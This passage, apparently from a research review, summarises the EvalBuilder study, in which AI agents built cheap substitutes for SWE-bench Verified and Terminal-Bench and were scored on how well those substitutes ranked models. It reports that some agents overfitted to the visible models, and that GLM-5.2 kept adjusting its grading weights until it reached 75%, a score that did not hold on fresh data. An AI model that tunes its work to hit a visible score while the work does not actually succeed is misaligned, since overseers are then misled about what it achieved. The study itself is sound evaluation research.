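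*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an even clearer target. Each agent had 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks) or Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line. The agent could see how seven models had performed on the original and run those models on its own tasks. Three more models stayed hidden until the end.

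The main measure was how often a substitute ranked a pair of models in the same order as the original, where guessing would give 50%. The best results were 68.9% for Terminal-Bench, by Claude Opus 4.7, and 61.9% for SWE-bench Verified, by GPT-5.4. Five of the ten substitutes did worse than guessing.

Some agents seem to have fitted their tests too closely to the models they could see. The substitute that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. GLM-5.2 kept adjusting the weights in its grading formula until it reached 75% on the visible models, but its submitted benchmark scored 55% when Zhu and colleagues collected new responses from the same models.
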